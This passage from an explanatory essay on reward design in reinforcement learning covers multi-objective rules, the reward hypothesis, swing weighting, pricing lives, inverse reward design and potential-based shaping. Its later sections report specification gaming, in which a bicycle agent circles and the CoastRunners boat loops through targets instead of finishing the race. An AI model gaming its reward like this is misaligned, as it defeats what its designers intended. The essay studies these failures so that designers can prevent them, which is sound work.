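A rule's effect also depends on whether it applies to averages or to single runs. Skalse and Abate define theirs on expected returns. If the agent may toss a coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), its expected return is (5, 5), which a max-min rule on expected returns ranks above the balanced (4, 4). A constraint that the second outcome must average at least 3 allows the agent to follow (10, 0) in 70 per cent of runs, and those runs produce none of the second outcome. To secure the balance in every run, the designer has to apply the rule to each run's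 totals before averaging.

Algorithms exist for training on several of these rules, but they take more than an ordinary reward function. A tiered reward comes closer to strict priority while remaining a single number. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, sort the states of a task into levels of desirability and set the rewards far enough apart that no amount of time at one level makes up for missing a better one. With obstacles, ordinary states and goals, where obstacles and goals end the run, the condition is

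r(obstacle) < r(ordinary) / (1 − γ) < r(goal)

The middle term is the total reward for wandering through ordinary states forever. Reaching the goal must earn more than this total, and hitting an obstacle must earn less.

A designer can put the three rewards in the right order and still get a bad policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards for the Russell and Norvig grid, all with obstacle below ordinary below goal. In 90.5 per cent of cases, the resulting policy was inferior to another that was at least as likely to have reached the goal by any given time and no more likely to have hit the obstacle. The exact share depends on how they drew the numbers. In one of their examples, the obstacle is −1, ordinary squares are −0.9 and the goal is 0, with γ = 0.9. Wandering for ever then gives a total discounted reward of −9, while hitting the obstacle ends the episode with −1, so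 hitting the obstacle is better than wandering.

With more than three levels, the gaps between rewards have to grow quickly. Their rule makes the reward at each level more than 1/(1 − γ) times as negative as at the level above, with the top level at zero or just below it. At γ = 0.9, four levels could have rewards of 0, −0.1, −2 and −30. With OpenAI Five's 180-second horizon, 1/(1 − γ) is about 1,350, so if the second-best level of four had a reward of −0.1 per step, the worst would need a reward below −180,000. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would erase most of these differences.

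Zhou and colleagues prove that a tiered reward always yields a policy that no other policy beats on every count, even if the designer doesn't know how the environment works. Many policies meet this standard, and the proof doesn't help the designer choose among them. For example, they treat two policies as equally good if one has a 5 per cent better chance of reaching the goal but an 8 per cent higher chance of hitting an obstacle, so a designer who prefers one of them still needs weights.

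### What a single reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be adequately described as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives over time. If so, a designer who uses a constraint has not yet found the right reward. Most work on the hypothesis considers Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as an objective combining several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Objectives that use constraints, strict priority, max-min or thresholds therefore have no equivalent single reward, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy meets. The theorem resembles one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which showed that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted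 sum of its members' utilities.

This theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, which is more than many designers need. If a designer only wants one particular policy to rank first, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward can achieve this. For instance, the agent could earn 1 whenever it does what the policy would do. Such a reward could select the (4, 4) policy, which no weights on the two outcomes can do, but the designer would have to know the policy before training. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training on a hard task seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

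Abel and colleagues show that a single reward can fail even to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. For example, an agent might alternate between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The designer accepts red then blue, or blue then red, but not the same colour twice. Under a Markov reward, each button press earns a fixed amount that depends only on the room and the colour. The two acceptable policies therefore have the same total return as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both score higher than both unacceptable policies. For a similar reason, a Markov reward can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent's state is just its position.

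Such cases also arise outside contrived tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. This happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. Often, though, a reward could still place all the acceptable policies above all the others if the acceptable ones didn't have to tie for first place, which would be enough for many designers.

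The button task becomes easy if the agent's state includes the last colour it pressed. A reward machine similarly tracks what has happened so far and changes the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines and linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can both express the ranking in the button task. It also gives a ranking that a Markov reward can express but temporal logic can't. Another remedy is to use several rewards at once. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), any set of deterministic policies can be picked out by some set of rewards.

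### The axioms behind a single number

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that a reward can express preferences between gambles over whole histories of events if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, either one is better or both are equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when each is mixed with the same chance of a third gamble. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B.

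These four axioms already guarantee a number for every complete history. One could define the reward at each step as the change in that number, but computing it might require remembering everything that had happened. The fifth axiom removes this need by requiring that putting the same event before two different futures multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on the event. This factor is the discount, and it may differ between events.

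A constraint on averages violates independence, as another invented case shows. The designer wants as many kills as possible from a policy that wins at least half its matches. Policy P averages 10 kills a match and wins 50 per cent, while policy Q averages 30 kills and wins 40 per cent. P ranks higher because Q misses the limit. Suppose the agent instead flips a coin before each match to choose between one of these policies and a third, which averages 10 kills and wins 70 per cent. The mixture with P averages 10 kills and 60 per cent wins, and the mixture with Q averages 20 kills and 55 per cent wins. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with Q now ranks higher, even though both include the same third policy.

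Continuity also fails. Suppose policy R gets 5 kills and wins 50 per cent, so it ranks between P and Q. Pure P ranks above R, but any mixture of P with even a little Q falls below the limit and ranks under R, so no mixture is exactly as good as R.

Defenders of the single number can treat such reversals as a fault in the constraint. An agent has to act somehow, and any consistent way of acting implies a rate of exchange between kills and wins, so it may be better to choose that rate openly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also answers the familiar objection that people often violate the axioms. It argues that how people behave in pursuit of a goal is separate from whether the goal is rational.

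Critics can question whether goals must satisfy all of the axioms. The philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed virtues such as justice and mercy that may not be comparable, and being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. The independence axiom met with scepticism when von Neumann and Morgenstern first published their theory. A designer may also have good reason to make a safety limit absolute instead of giving each violation a penalty that other rewards can outweigh.

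Caution about risk is also hard to express in a reward, even though it can be perfectly rational. An owner might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a curve to the total, so that each further unit adds less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can do this across all conceivable sequences of events, as long as γ is at least 0.5. If a reward ranks every sequence in the same order as the original, its returns must be the original returns rescaled and shifted, which leaves the attitude to risk unchanged. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already earned, so adding the running total to the state can solve the problem.

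Memory does not help with instructions about what must remain possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate show that for any known environment there is a reward that expresses such an instruction, but no single reward works in every environment. To write the reward for a particular environment, the designer would have to list the states from which return is possible, and people often use reinforcement learning because they don't know the environment that well.

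These results weaken the case for hand-written weighted sums more than they weaken Sutton's hypothesis. If a designer accepts the five axioms and can record enough of the past in the state, a suitable reward exists. But that reward may not be a weighted sum of the few outcomes the designer thought to count, and the proofs don't supply the numbers for a real task.

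## Getting the weights from people

For a real task, people have to supply the weights. Before asking for them, a designer needs to decide what each weight will multiply, because no weight can fix an outcome term that measures the wrong thing.

### Defining the outcomes

Knox and colleagues tried to write three outcome terms for a self-driving car with passengers and had trouble with all three. The obvious measure of progress to the destination is the share of the route that the car covers in each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. Suppose one ride service always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5, so they tie at any weight, but Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the service that cancels for their own commutes.

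The measure wrongly gives every kilometre the same value. A better one would estimate how much each drop-off point is worth to the passenger. Points far from both the start and the destination are generally worth least, but the value also depends on the errand. Stopping short of a drug store matters much more to someone who urgently needs medicine than to someone who wants a snack. The car usually can't detect which of these passengers it has, though passengers could choose to say.

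The second term, obeying the law, is hard to express in a single unit because penalties include fines, hours lost in court and perhaps time in prison, with no obvious conversion between them. A designer who also includes harm to other people may count a crash twice, once as an offence and once as a collision. The third term, passenger experience, could be measured with surveys, but these rely on biased self-reports and could annoy passengers if every ride ended with one. Whether people use the service again might be a better measure.

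*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), a British government introduction to choosing between options when objectives conflict, advises that the objectives listed should describe what is needed, not how to achieve it. This matches the textbook advice on rewards. For example, a planned training centre can have "maximise training capacity" as an objective, but not "maximise number of trainers", because hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity.

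### Swing weights

Decision analysts help organisations choose between options when objectives conflict, and their most common model is also a weighted sum:

v = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + w₃v₃(x₃) + …

Here each vᵢ converts the score on one outcome to a common scale, say from 0 for the worst level being considered to 1 for the best. The weights add up to 1. A weight in this model is therefore the value of moving an outcome from its worst level to its best, a change analysts call a swing.

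Many people set weights by asking how important each outcome is. In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) call this an inadequately defined question and point out that importance weights have no mathematical definition. If someone says that winning is ten times as important as kills, they might be comparing one win with one kill, or a perfect season with a day of many kills. Two people with the same priorities could give quite different answers because they imagined different amounts.

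Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in a 1976 book that Parnell and Trainor quote, ask instead about specific improvements. People imagine every outcome at its worst level and choose which one they would rather move to its best level. In the usual procedure, the most valuable of these moves, or swings, gets 100 points, and a swing worth half as much gets 50. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is clearly important, but if all the cars score about the same on safety, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps the family choose.

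In the invented game, policies A, B and C won 40 to 60 per cent of matches, with 5 to 40 kills and 100 to 900 points of base damage. Suppose the designer values the swing in wins most, the swing in kills 30 per cent as much and the swing in damage 10 per cent as much. If value rises linearly with each measure, dividing each swing weight by the measure's range gives its weight in the reward function.

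| Outcome | Range | Swing weight | Reward weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins per match | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 100 / 0.2 = 500 |
| Kills | 5 to 40 | 30 | 30 / 35 = 0.86 |
| Base damage | 100 to 900 | 10 | 10 / 800 = 0.0125 |

A win is now worth about 583 kills, and policy B scores slightly higher than C. Few designers would have guessed 583. They can much more easily judge whether 35 extra kills a match are worth a third of a 20-point rise in the win rate, and the choice between B and C depends almost entirely on that judgement. With these weights for wins and damage, C overtakes B when the swing weight for kills passes 32.5.

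Ignoring the range distorts the weight. If the available policies won between 54 and 56 per cent of matches, the swing in wins would be a tenth as large and should get 10 points, and the same division would again give 500 per win. Someone who still answered 100 because winning is so important would set the weight at 5,000.

People do make this mistake. Fischer (1995) tested three methods in two experiments and found that direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. An earlier experiment, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights when the range changed, but by less than the theory requires. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, partly defend people's ratings, because their results suggested that people have plausible ranges in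 mind when they rate importance and reasonably refuse to change their weights after a superficial change to the options. This would make importance ratings less arbitrary, but a designer would still have to find out which ranges people had imagined.

Explaining the theory does not always help. Parnell and Trainor's students at West Point said they understood swing weights, but went back to rating importance whenever they thought they understood the outcomes. Parnell and Trainor therefore use a grid with importance along one side and range of variation along the other. Participants place each outcome in a cell before giving it a number, and an outcome that is higher on both must get a larger weight. When the US Army used the method in 2005 to compare about 100 bases, three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define the grid's two sides.

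Swing weighting is harder to apply to a reward function than to a choice of cars because the options don't exist yet. The Government Analysis Function distinguishes a local scale, which runs from the worst actual option to the best, from a global scale, which analysts set independently of the options. A reward designer needs a global scale wide enough to include policies that training may discover later. A designer who knew only policies A and B, and not C, would have asked about the swing from 5 to 20 kills, and would be assuming that each kill from the 21st to the 40th is worth as much as each earlier one.

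### A common currency

Another way to make outcomes comparable is to express them all in the same unit, which in practice means money. Knox and colleagues suggest scoring a drive by the change it causes in expected net profit, added up across everyone it affects. The prices of the outcomes would then serve as their weights. Knox and colleagues were surprised to find that some outcomes without a market price already had a fairly straightforward monetary value.

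The best-known example is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) put it at $11.6 million for 2020. The current figure is $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025. Both figures are based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

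A designer can turn this into an exchange rate. At this price, a ride with a net benefit of $10 before counting safety is worth taking if it adds less than about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of killing someone. Any reward function with weights on both trips and deaths contains such a number, though many people would dislike seeing it written in a specification.

The department also updates the figure, which was $9.1 million for 2012, to reflect changes in prices and real incomes. If a designer updated the fares and fuel costs in a reward function but kept the 2020 figure, the function would gradually give lives less weight relative to fares and fuel.

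Some people object to setting such a price at all. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes a society averse to pricing health and life, and notes that the US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. Others doubt that the estimates are precise. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting money values on the health benefits of its air pollution rules while it considered other techniques, because the estimates had conveyed more certainty than was warranted.

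After that decision, the economist Marshall Burke said the EPA was putting "zero value on human life", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). An EPA spokesperson replied that leaving out a money value is not the same as ignoring the health effects. That can be true of an agency whose officials read other evidence besides the cost-benefit total, but a learning system trained on a single reward number gives zero weight to any outcome which that number leaves out. *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly concludes that in environmental policy, valuing such things is problematic but not valuing them is more so.

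Using the standard price for a life in a reward function raises two further difficulties. The price describes small risks spread over many people, and someone who would accept $142 to run a one-in-100,000 risk would not usually accept $14.2 million to die. A reward function applies the same price at every probability, including near certainty. The price may also differ between people. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at double the adult rate. It returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026 because of legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

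### Whose weights count

The stakeholders in a self-driving car include its passengers, the taxi company, the manufacturer, regulators, pedestrians and people who live along the road. Knox and colleagues point out that these stakeholders' interests may deserve different weight in different regions, since driving culture varies. An ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the local context as an input.

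Adding up everyone's gains in money counts a dollar equally whoever receives it, so people who can pay more for a quiet street or a faster trip have more influence on the total. Other methods require someone to decide who takes part. The Government Analysis Function recommends appointing some of the stakeholders as "decision stakeholders", and only their preferences enter the model formally. Everyone else can advise and persuade. Technical experts say how well each option performs, and should not express preferences while in that role. For a self-driving car, whoever makes the appointments can decide whether pedestrians have any direct say.

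Parnell and Trainor give a procedure for groups. Each member spreads 100 points over the outcomes, those with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on a ranking. Members then vote on the sizes of the weights, keeping to the agreed ranking, and the analyst averages the results, with more discussion and voting if needed. If disagreements remain, the analyst records them and checks whether they would change the decision. Parnell and Trainor find that such disagreements often don't change it.

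In the game, it doesn't matter whether members give the swing in kills 35 points or 60, because C is the best of the three policies either way. A disagreement between 20 and 60 does matter, because 20 would select a different policy. Averaging the two gives 40, which selects C, so the answer of 20 doesn't change the result. Averaging also gives members a reason to exaggerate, though having to explain an extreme answer to the group probably discourages some of this.

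This kind of check is easy with a fixed list of options but hard with a learning system, where each new set of weights may require another training run. Knox and colleagues mention that some algorithms avoid this by learning a range of policies before anyone chooses the weights. Stakeholders could then compare what the policies do instead of arguing about numbers, though they would still have to pick one.

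### Treating stated weights as evidence

So far the designer has used the weights that people state. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats them as evidence of what the designer wants. It argues that designers choose weights with particular situations in mind and check that the resulting behaviour looks right there. The weights are therefore evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but perhaps not in others.

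Write w̃ for the stated weights and w* for the intended ones. Let μ(w̃) be the expected outcome counts in the designer's test environment when an agent acts on the stated weights. The model then assumes

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · μ(w̃))

so a designer is more likely to write down weights that lead to good behaviour, as judged by the intended weights, in the test environment. The number β describes how competent the designer is. At β = 0 the stated weights are random, and as β grows the designer comes closer to always choosing the best. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of each possible set of intended weights w:

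P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the candidate weights w before seeing the stated weights. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from looking likely merely because it gives every behaviour a high score.

In the paper's main example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths while keeping off the grass where possible. Her test map has no lava, and she doesn't think about lava. Suppose two candidates for her intended weights differ only on lava, with one giving it 0 and the other −100. Every behaviour on the test map has a lava count of zero, so both candidates give the same exponential and the same Z, and Alice's stated weights don't change the odds between them. Her stated weights do count against a candidate that gives grass a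 positive weight, because they keep the robot off the grass on the test map.

When the robot later meets lava, it samples candidate sets of weights and plans a route that does well under the worst of them. Some candidates give lava a very low reward, so the robot goes around it. Planning for the average candidate would ignore the uncertainty, since the average is a single set of weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps with 5 per cent lava. Robots using the inference entered lava much less often than robots that took the stated weights literally. The inference also helped when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square, which looked unusual on lava squares. Every method did much worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as a target.

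A robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also works only if its candidates include the right answer or something near it, and it assumes that designers make simple, unsystematic errors. The experiments involved no human designers, so they don't show whether real mistakes fit that assumption.

### One environment at a time

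Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested a related method on people in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in every test environment, but tuning the weights to fix one environment often breaks another. The researchers let people write separate weights for each environment. They then multiplied together the inverse reward design model's probabilities for each environment to find which intended weights would best explain all the weights people wrote.

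In one study, 30 people set sliders to guide a simulated agent across five grids with different kinds of terrain. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried both the separate and the joint method. In environments the participants had not seen, Ratner and colleagues measured quality by regret, which is how far the resulting behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward.

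Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. Participants also found it much easier. Some of the gain could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the task, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the jointly designed weights. This helped, but the separately designed weights still did better.

Follow-up studies on the grids found smaller gains, averaging 25.7 per cent less time and 43.6 per cent less regret. Separate design did best when each grid contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. Each subproblem was as hard as the whole problem when every grid contained all five, and the task was easy with either method when each contained only two. The saving in time was clear with five grids but not with three, seven or nine.

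Ratner and colleagues also showed these participants the path the agent should take, so that there was a correct answer to compare against. Real designers don't have this advantage. The studies therefore measured how well people can find weights for behaviour they can already see, not how well the method works for people who are still deciding what they want.

### From objectives to weights by asking questions

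*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, published in August 2026, covers the whole process from describing a task in ordinary language to producing a set of weights. It is meant for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning.

The designer first lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until the answers seem fundamental. For a car, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time. The designer then finds something measurable for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds for time. Finding a good measure can be hard. The paper suggests peak acceleration or jerk as a measure of collisions, but a heavy car can hit a pedestrian with little effect on its own motion. If an agent could game a measure, the paper advises using several different ones.

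This usually produces more measures than the designer wants to pay for, so the next step uses a causal diagram to find a cheaper set. A measure is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the diagram and all its direct causes are covered. Suppose hard braking causes tyre wear, and hard braking and cabin noise together cause passenger discomfort. Measuring discomfort costs 10, tyre wear 4, braking 3 and noise 5. The designer could cover discomfort and tyre wear by measuring both directly for 14, or by measuring braking and noise for 8. The cheapest set cuts every path from a root cause to an outcome the designer wants to cover at the lowest total cost, and standard network flow algorithms find it quickly.

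This step assumes that the designer can work out the causes. It is also in tension with the textbook advice to reward outcomes rather than ways of achieving them, because it may replace discomfort with braking in the reward function. Even a designer who knows every cause of discomfort may not know how the causes combine, and a weighted sum of braking and noise will match discomfort only if their effects roughly add up.

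The last step fits the weights with "would you rather" questions about two imaginary runs. Developers of language models also learn rewards from people's comparisons, though usually of real outputs. If someone prefers run 1, with outcome totals x, to run 2, with totals y, then the weights must satisfy

w · (x − y) ≥ 0

which rules out every set of weights on the wrong side of a flat boundary. The method constructs each pair of runs so that the boundary passes through the middle of the region that remains. With two outcomes this amounts to repeated halving. If a win is worth somewhere between 0 and 1,000 kills, the first question is whether one more win is worth giving up 500 kills. A "no" leaves 0 to 500, the next question is about 250, and ten answers narrow the range to about one kill. With more outcomes, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, times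 the logarithm of the precision required.

Because every question divides the remaining region, the answers can never contradict one another. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it also means the method can't detect a mistake. Someone who values a win at 600 kills but wrongly answers "no" to the first question will end up just below 500, however carefully they answer the rest. Asking some questions twice would expose errors like this, but would make the interview longer.

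The framework comes with proofs and small examples, but no experiment or user study. The proofs assume that the person's preferences fit a weighted sum and that every answer is correct. Fischer's participants didn't change their ratings of importance when the range changed, which is a reason to test the assumption of correct answers before relying on it.

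## Rewards for steps towards the goal

Suppose the answer to all these questions is that the designer cares only about winning. A reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else expresses this exactly, but an untrained agent hardly ever earns the 1. If a win takes ten correct choices in a row, each from four options with one correct, an agent acting at random wins about one match in a million.

Even when a reward arrives, it is hard to tell which actions led to it. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, Randløv (1998) imagines a rider who turns the handlebars slightly one way, slightly the other way and back again, and then gets a penalty because the bicycle has fallen over. Some of those turns may have caused the fall, and others may have delayed it. Enough practice can overcome this difficulty. Randløv mentions a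 program that came close to expert strength at backgammon by playing more than a million games against itself.

Rewarding success alone can make learning too slow, so many designers use rewards that arrive more often instead, as Booth, Knox and colleagues describe. In current robotics, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a yes-or-no signal for completing a task can still be too sparse to train on, while extra rewards speed up learning but may bias the objective.

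A weight of 1 on kills then both expresses a value and guides learning, and a number that works well for one purpose may work badly for the other. Knox notes that most projects have only one reward function, with the shaping mixed in, as in 13 of 19 driving papers he and his colleagues reviewed. He recommends first writing a reward function without shaping and then, if necessary, adding a separate shaping reward. The designer can then plot both returns during training and notice if the shaped return rises while the unshaped one falls.

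### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv's simulated rider learned to balance without shaping, with a penalty for falling as its only feedback. After about 500 falls on average, it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. This worked because an untrained rider falls constantly. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres.

A beginner on a bicycle would practically never reach a goal a kilometre away by accident. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to such a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that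 the reward function rewarded this circling.

Suppose, for example, that a bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle of radius 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer on one half of each lap and 60 metres farther away on the other, so each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, and the circling bicycle passes that total on its seventeenth lap. The straight ride earns points faster, but it ends at the goal, while the circling can go on for ever.

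OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets laid out along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems.

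The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

OpenAI took these rewards from a scoring system that other people had made for human players, who generally know that the aim of a race is to finish. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. They also point out that for someone who only wants to test a learning algorithm, finding a loophole like this is a good sign, because the agent maximised the score it was given.

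### Making the loop cancel

In both cases the agent could return to an earlier position with a net gain in reward. One remedy is to deduct, when the agent leaves a state, whatever it earned by entering it. A walker who gets a point for each metre climbed and loses one for each metre descended gains nothing by walking in circles, because every loop ends at the height where it began.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which plays the part of height and usually expresses how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

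F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, with each later reward discounted as usual, the additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the general case. For a run of N steps,

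shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can't affect the potential of the first state, because it doesn't choose where the run starts. The other term disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends. It also disappears if runs never end, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᴺ then shrinks towards zero. In both cases, all policies lose the same amount, Φ(first state), so the whole ranking of policies stays the same, including which one is best.

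Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment, so the guarantee holds only for rewards of this form unless more is known about the environment.

Klassen illustrates the theorem with a bicycle on a short track. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move forwards or backwards has a reward of -1, the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage forward movement, the designer adds 3 for each forward step between positions. In the potential-based version, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0 to follow the rule about endings.

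| | No shaping | +3 for moving forwards | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forwards | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forwards and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Final move into the goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Riding straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| Ten loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 77 |

With the simple bonus, each loop gains a point, so the agent always scores more by looping again than by finishing. The potential gives the same reward for a forward step, which is the encouragement the designer wanted, but each loop loses 2 points, as it would without shaping.

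The γ in the formula matters too. If a designer discounts rewards at 0.99 but uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), moving forwards adds 3 and moving back one step later subtracts only 2.97, so each loop again leaves a small net reward.

In the invented battle game, the designer could set the potential equal to the number of kills so far. The agent would still gain 1 for each kill when it happened, but it would lose the whole amount at the end of the match. Policy C, which prolonged matches and came out ahead because of its 40 kills, would gain nothing from them overall.

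A potential therefore does not encode what the designer values. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, a potential-based reward has the same effect as better initial estimates of future return. An agent that starts with the potentials as its estimates and gets no shaping reward makes the same updates throughout training as one that gets the shaping reward. This is close to Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to do a task into the initial value function.

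### Where the guarantee runs out

Designers often forget that final states must have a potential of zero. Grześ gives an example with two final states, a good one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and a bad one with no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the good state is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the bad one is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the bad state whenever γ exceeds about 0.1.

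Time limits count as endings too. Suppose the potential in the battle game measures damage to the enemy base, and the designer sets it to zero after a win or a loss but forgets to do so for draws at 1,000 steps. The agent then keeps its bonus if it draws with the enemy base almost destroyed, but loses the bonus if it wins. If the same state ends some matches and not others, the designer can set that state's potential to zero only in the matches that end there and keep the usual value in the rest.

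The theorem also concerns the ranking of policies, and training may not find the top-ranked one. Knox lists "tabular" among the assumptions people overlook. A tabular agent stores a separate estimate for each state, whereas modern systems use neural networks, which approximate these estimates and generalize across states. Shaping can change which imperfect policy such a system learns, for better or worse, even when every policy keeps its rank.

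A bad potential is still much safer than a bad bonus. According to a Brown University lecture (2024), a terrible choice can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. The ideal potential for a state is its true value, the return the best policy would get from that state. A designer who already knew this value would have little need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough guess.

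Ng and colleagues made such guesses for a grid in which moves went as intended 80 per cent of the time and each step gave a reward of −1. They estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag it picked up. Each flag could raise the potential only once, so returning to it earned nothing. Similarly, a potential based on progress around the course in CoastRunners would have given the agent nothing for returning to the same targets.

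Few reward functions for real projects meet all these conditions, and OpenAI Five's does not. Knox mentions two other safe methods. The designer can gradually reduce the shaping reward to zero during training, or use an outer process that selects the shaped reward and evaluates the results by the unshaped one.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tried the outer process on small simulated animals. They scored each animal's whole life by its fitness, which corresponds to the designer's objective, but the animal learned from a separate reward. They searched for the reward that produced the highest average fitness, whether or not it resembled fitness.

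The Hungry Thirsty grid, later used in a study of how experts design rewards, is six squares by six. Walls with gaps divide it into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners change from one animal's life to the next, so each animal has to find them. An animal can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating keeps hunger away for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10 per cent at each step.

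The animals lived for 75,000 steps and used a standard learning algorithm. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each giving one number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

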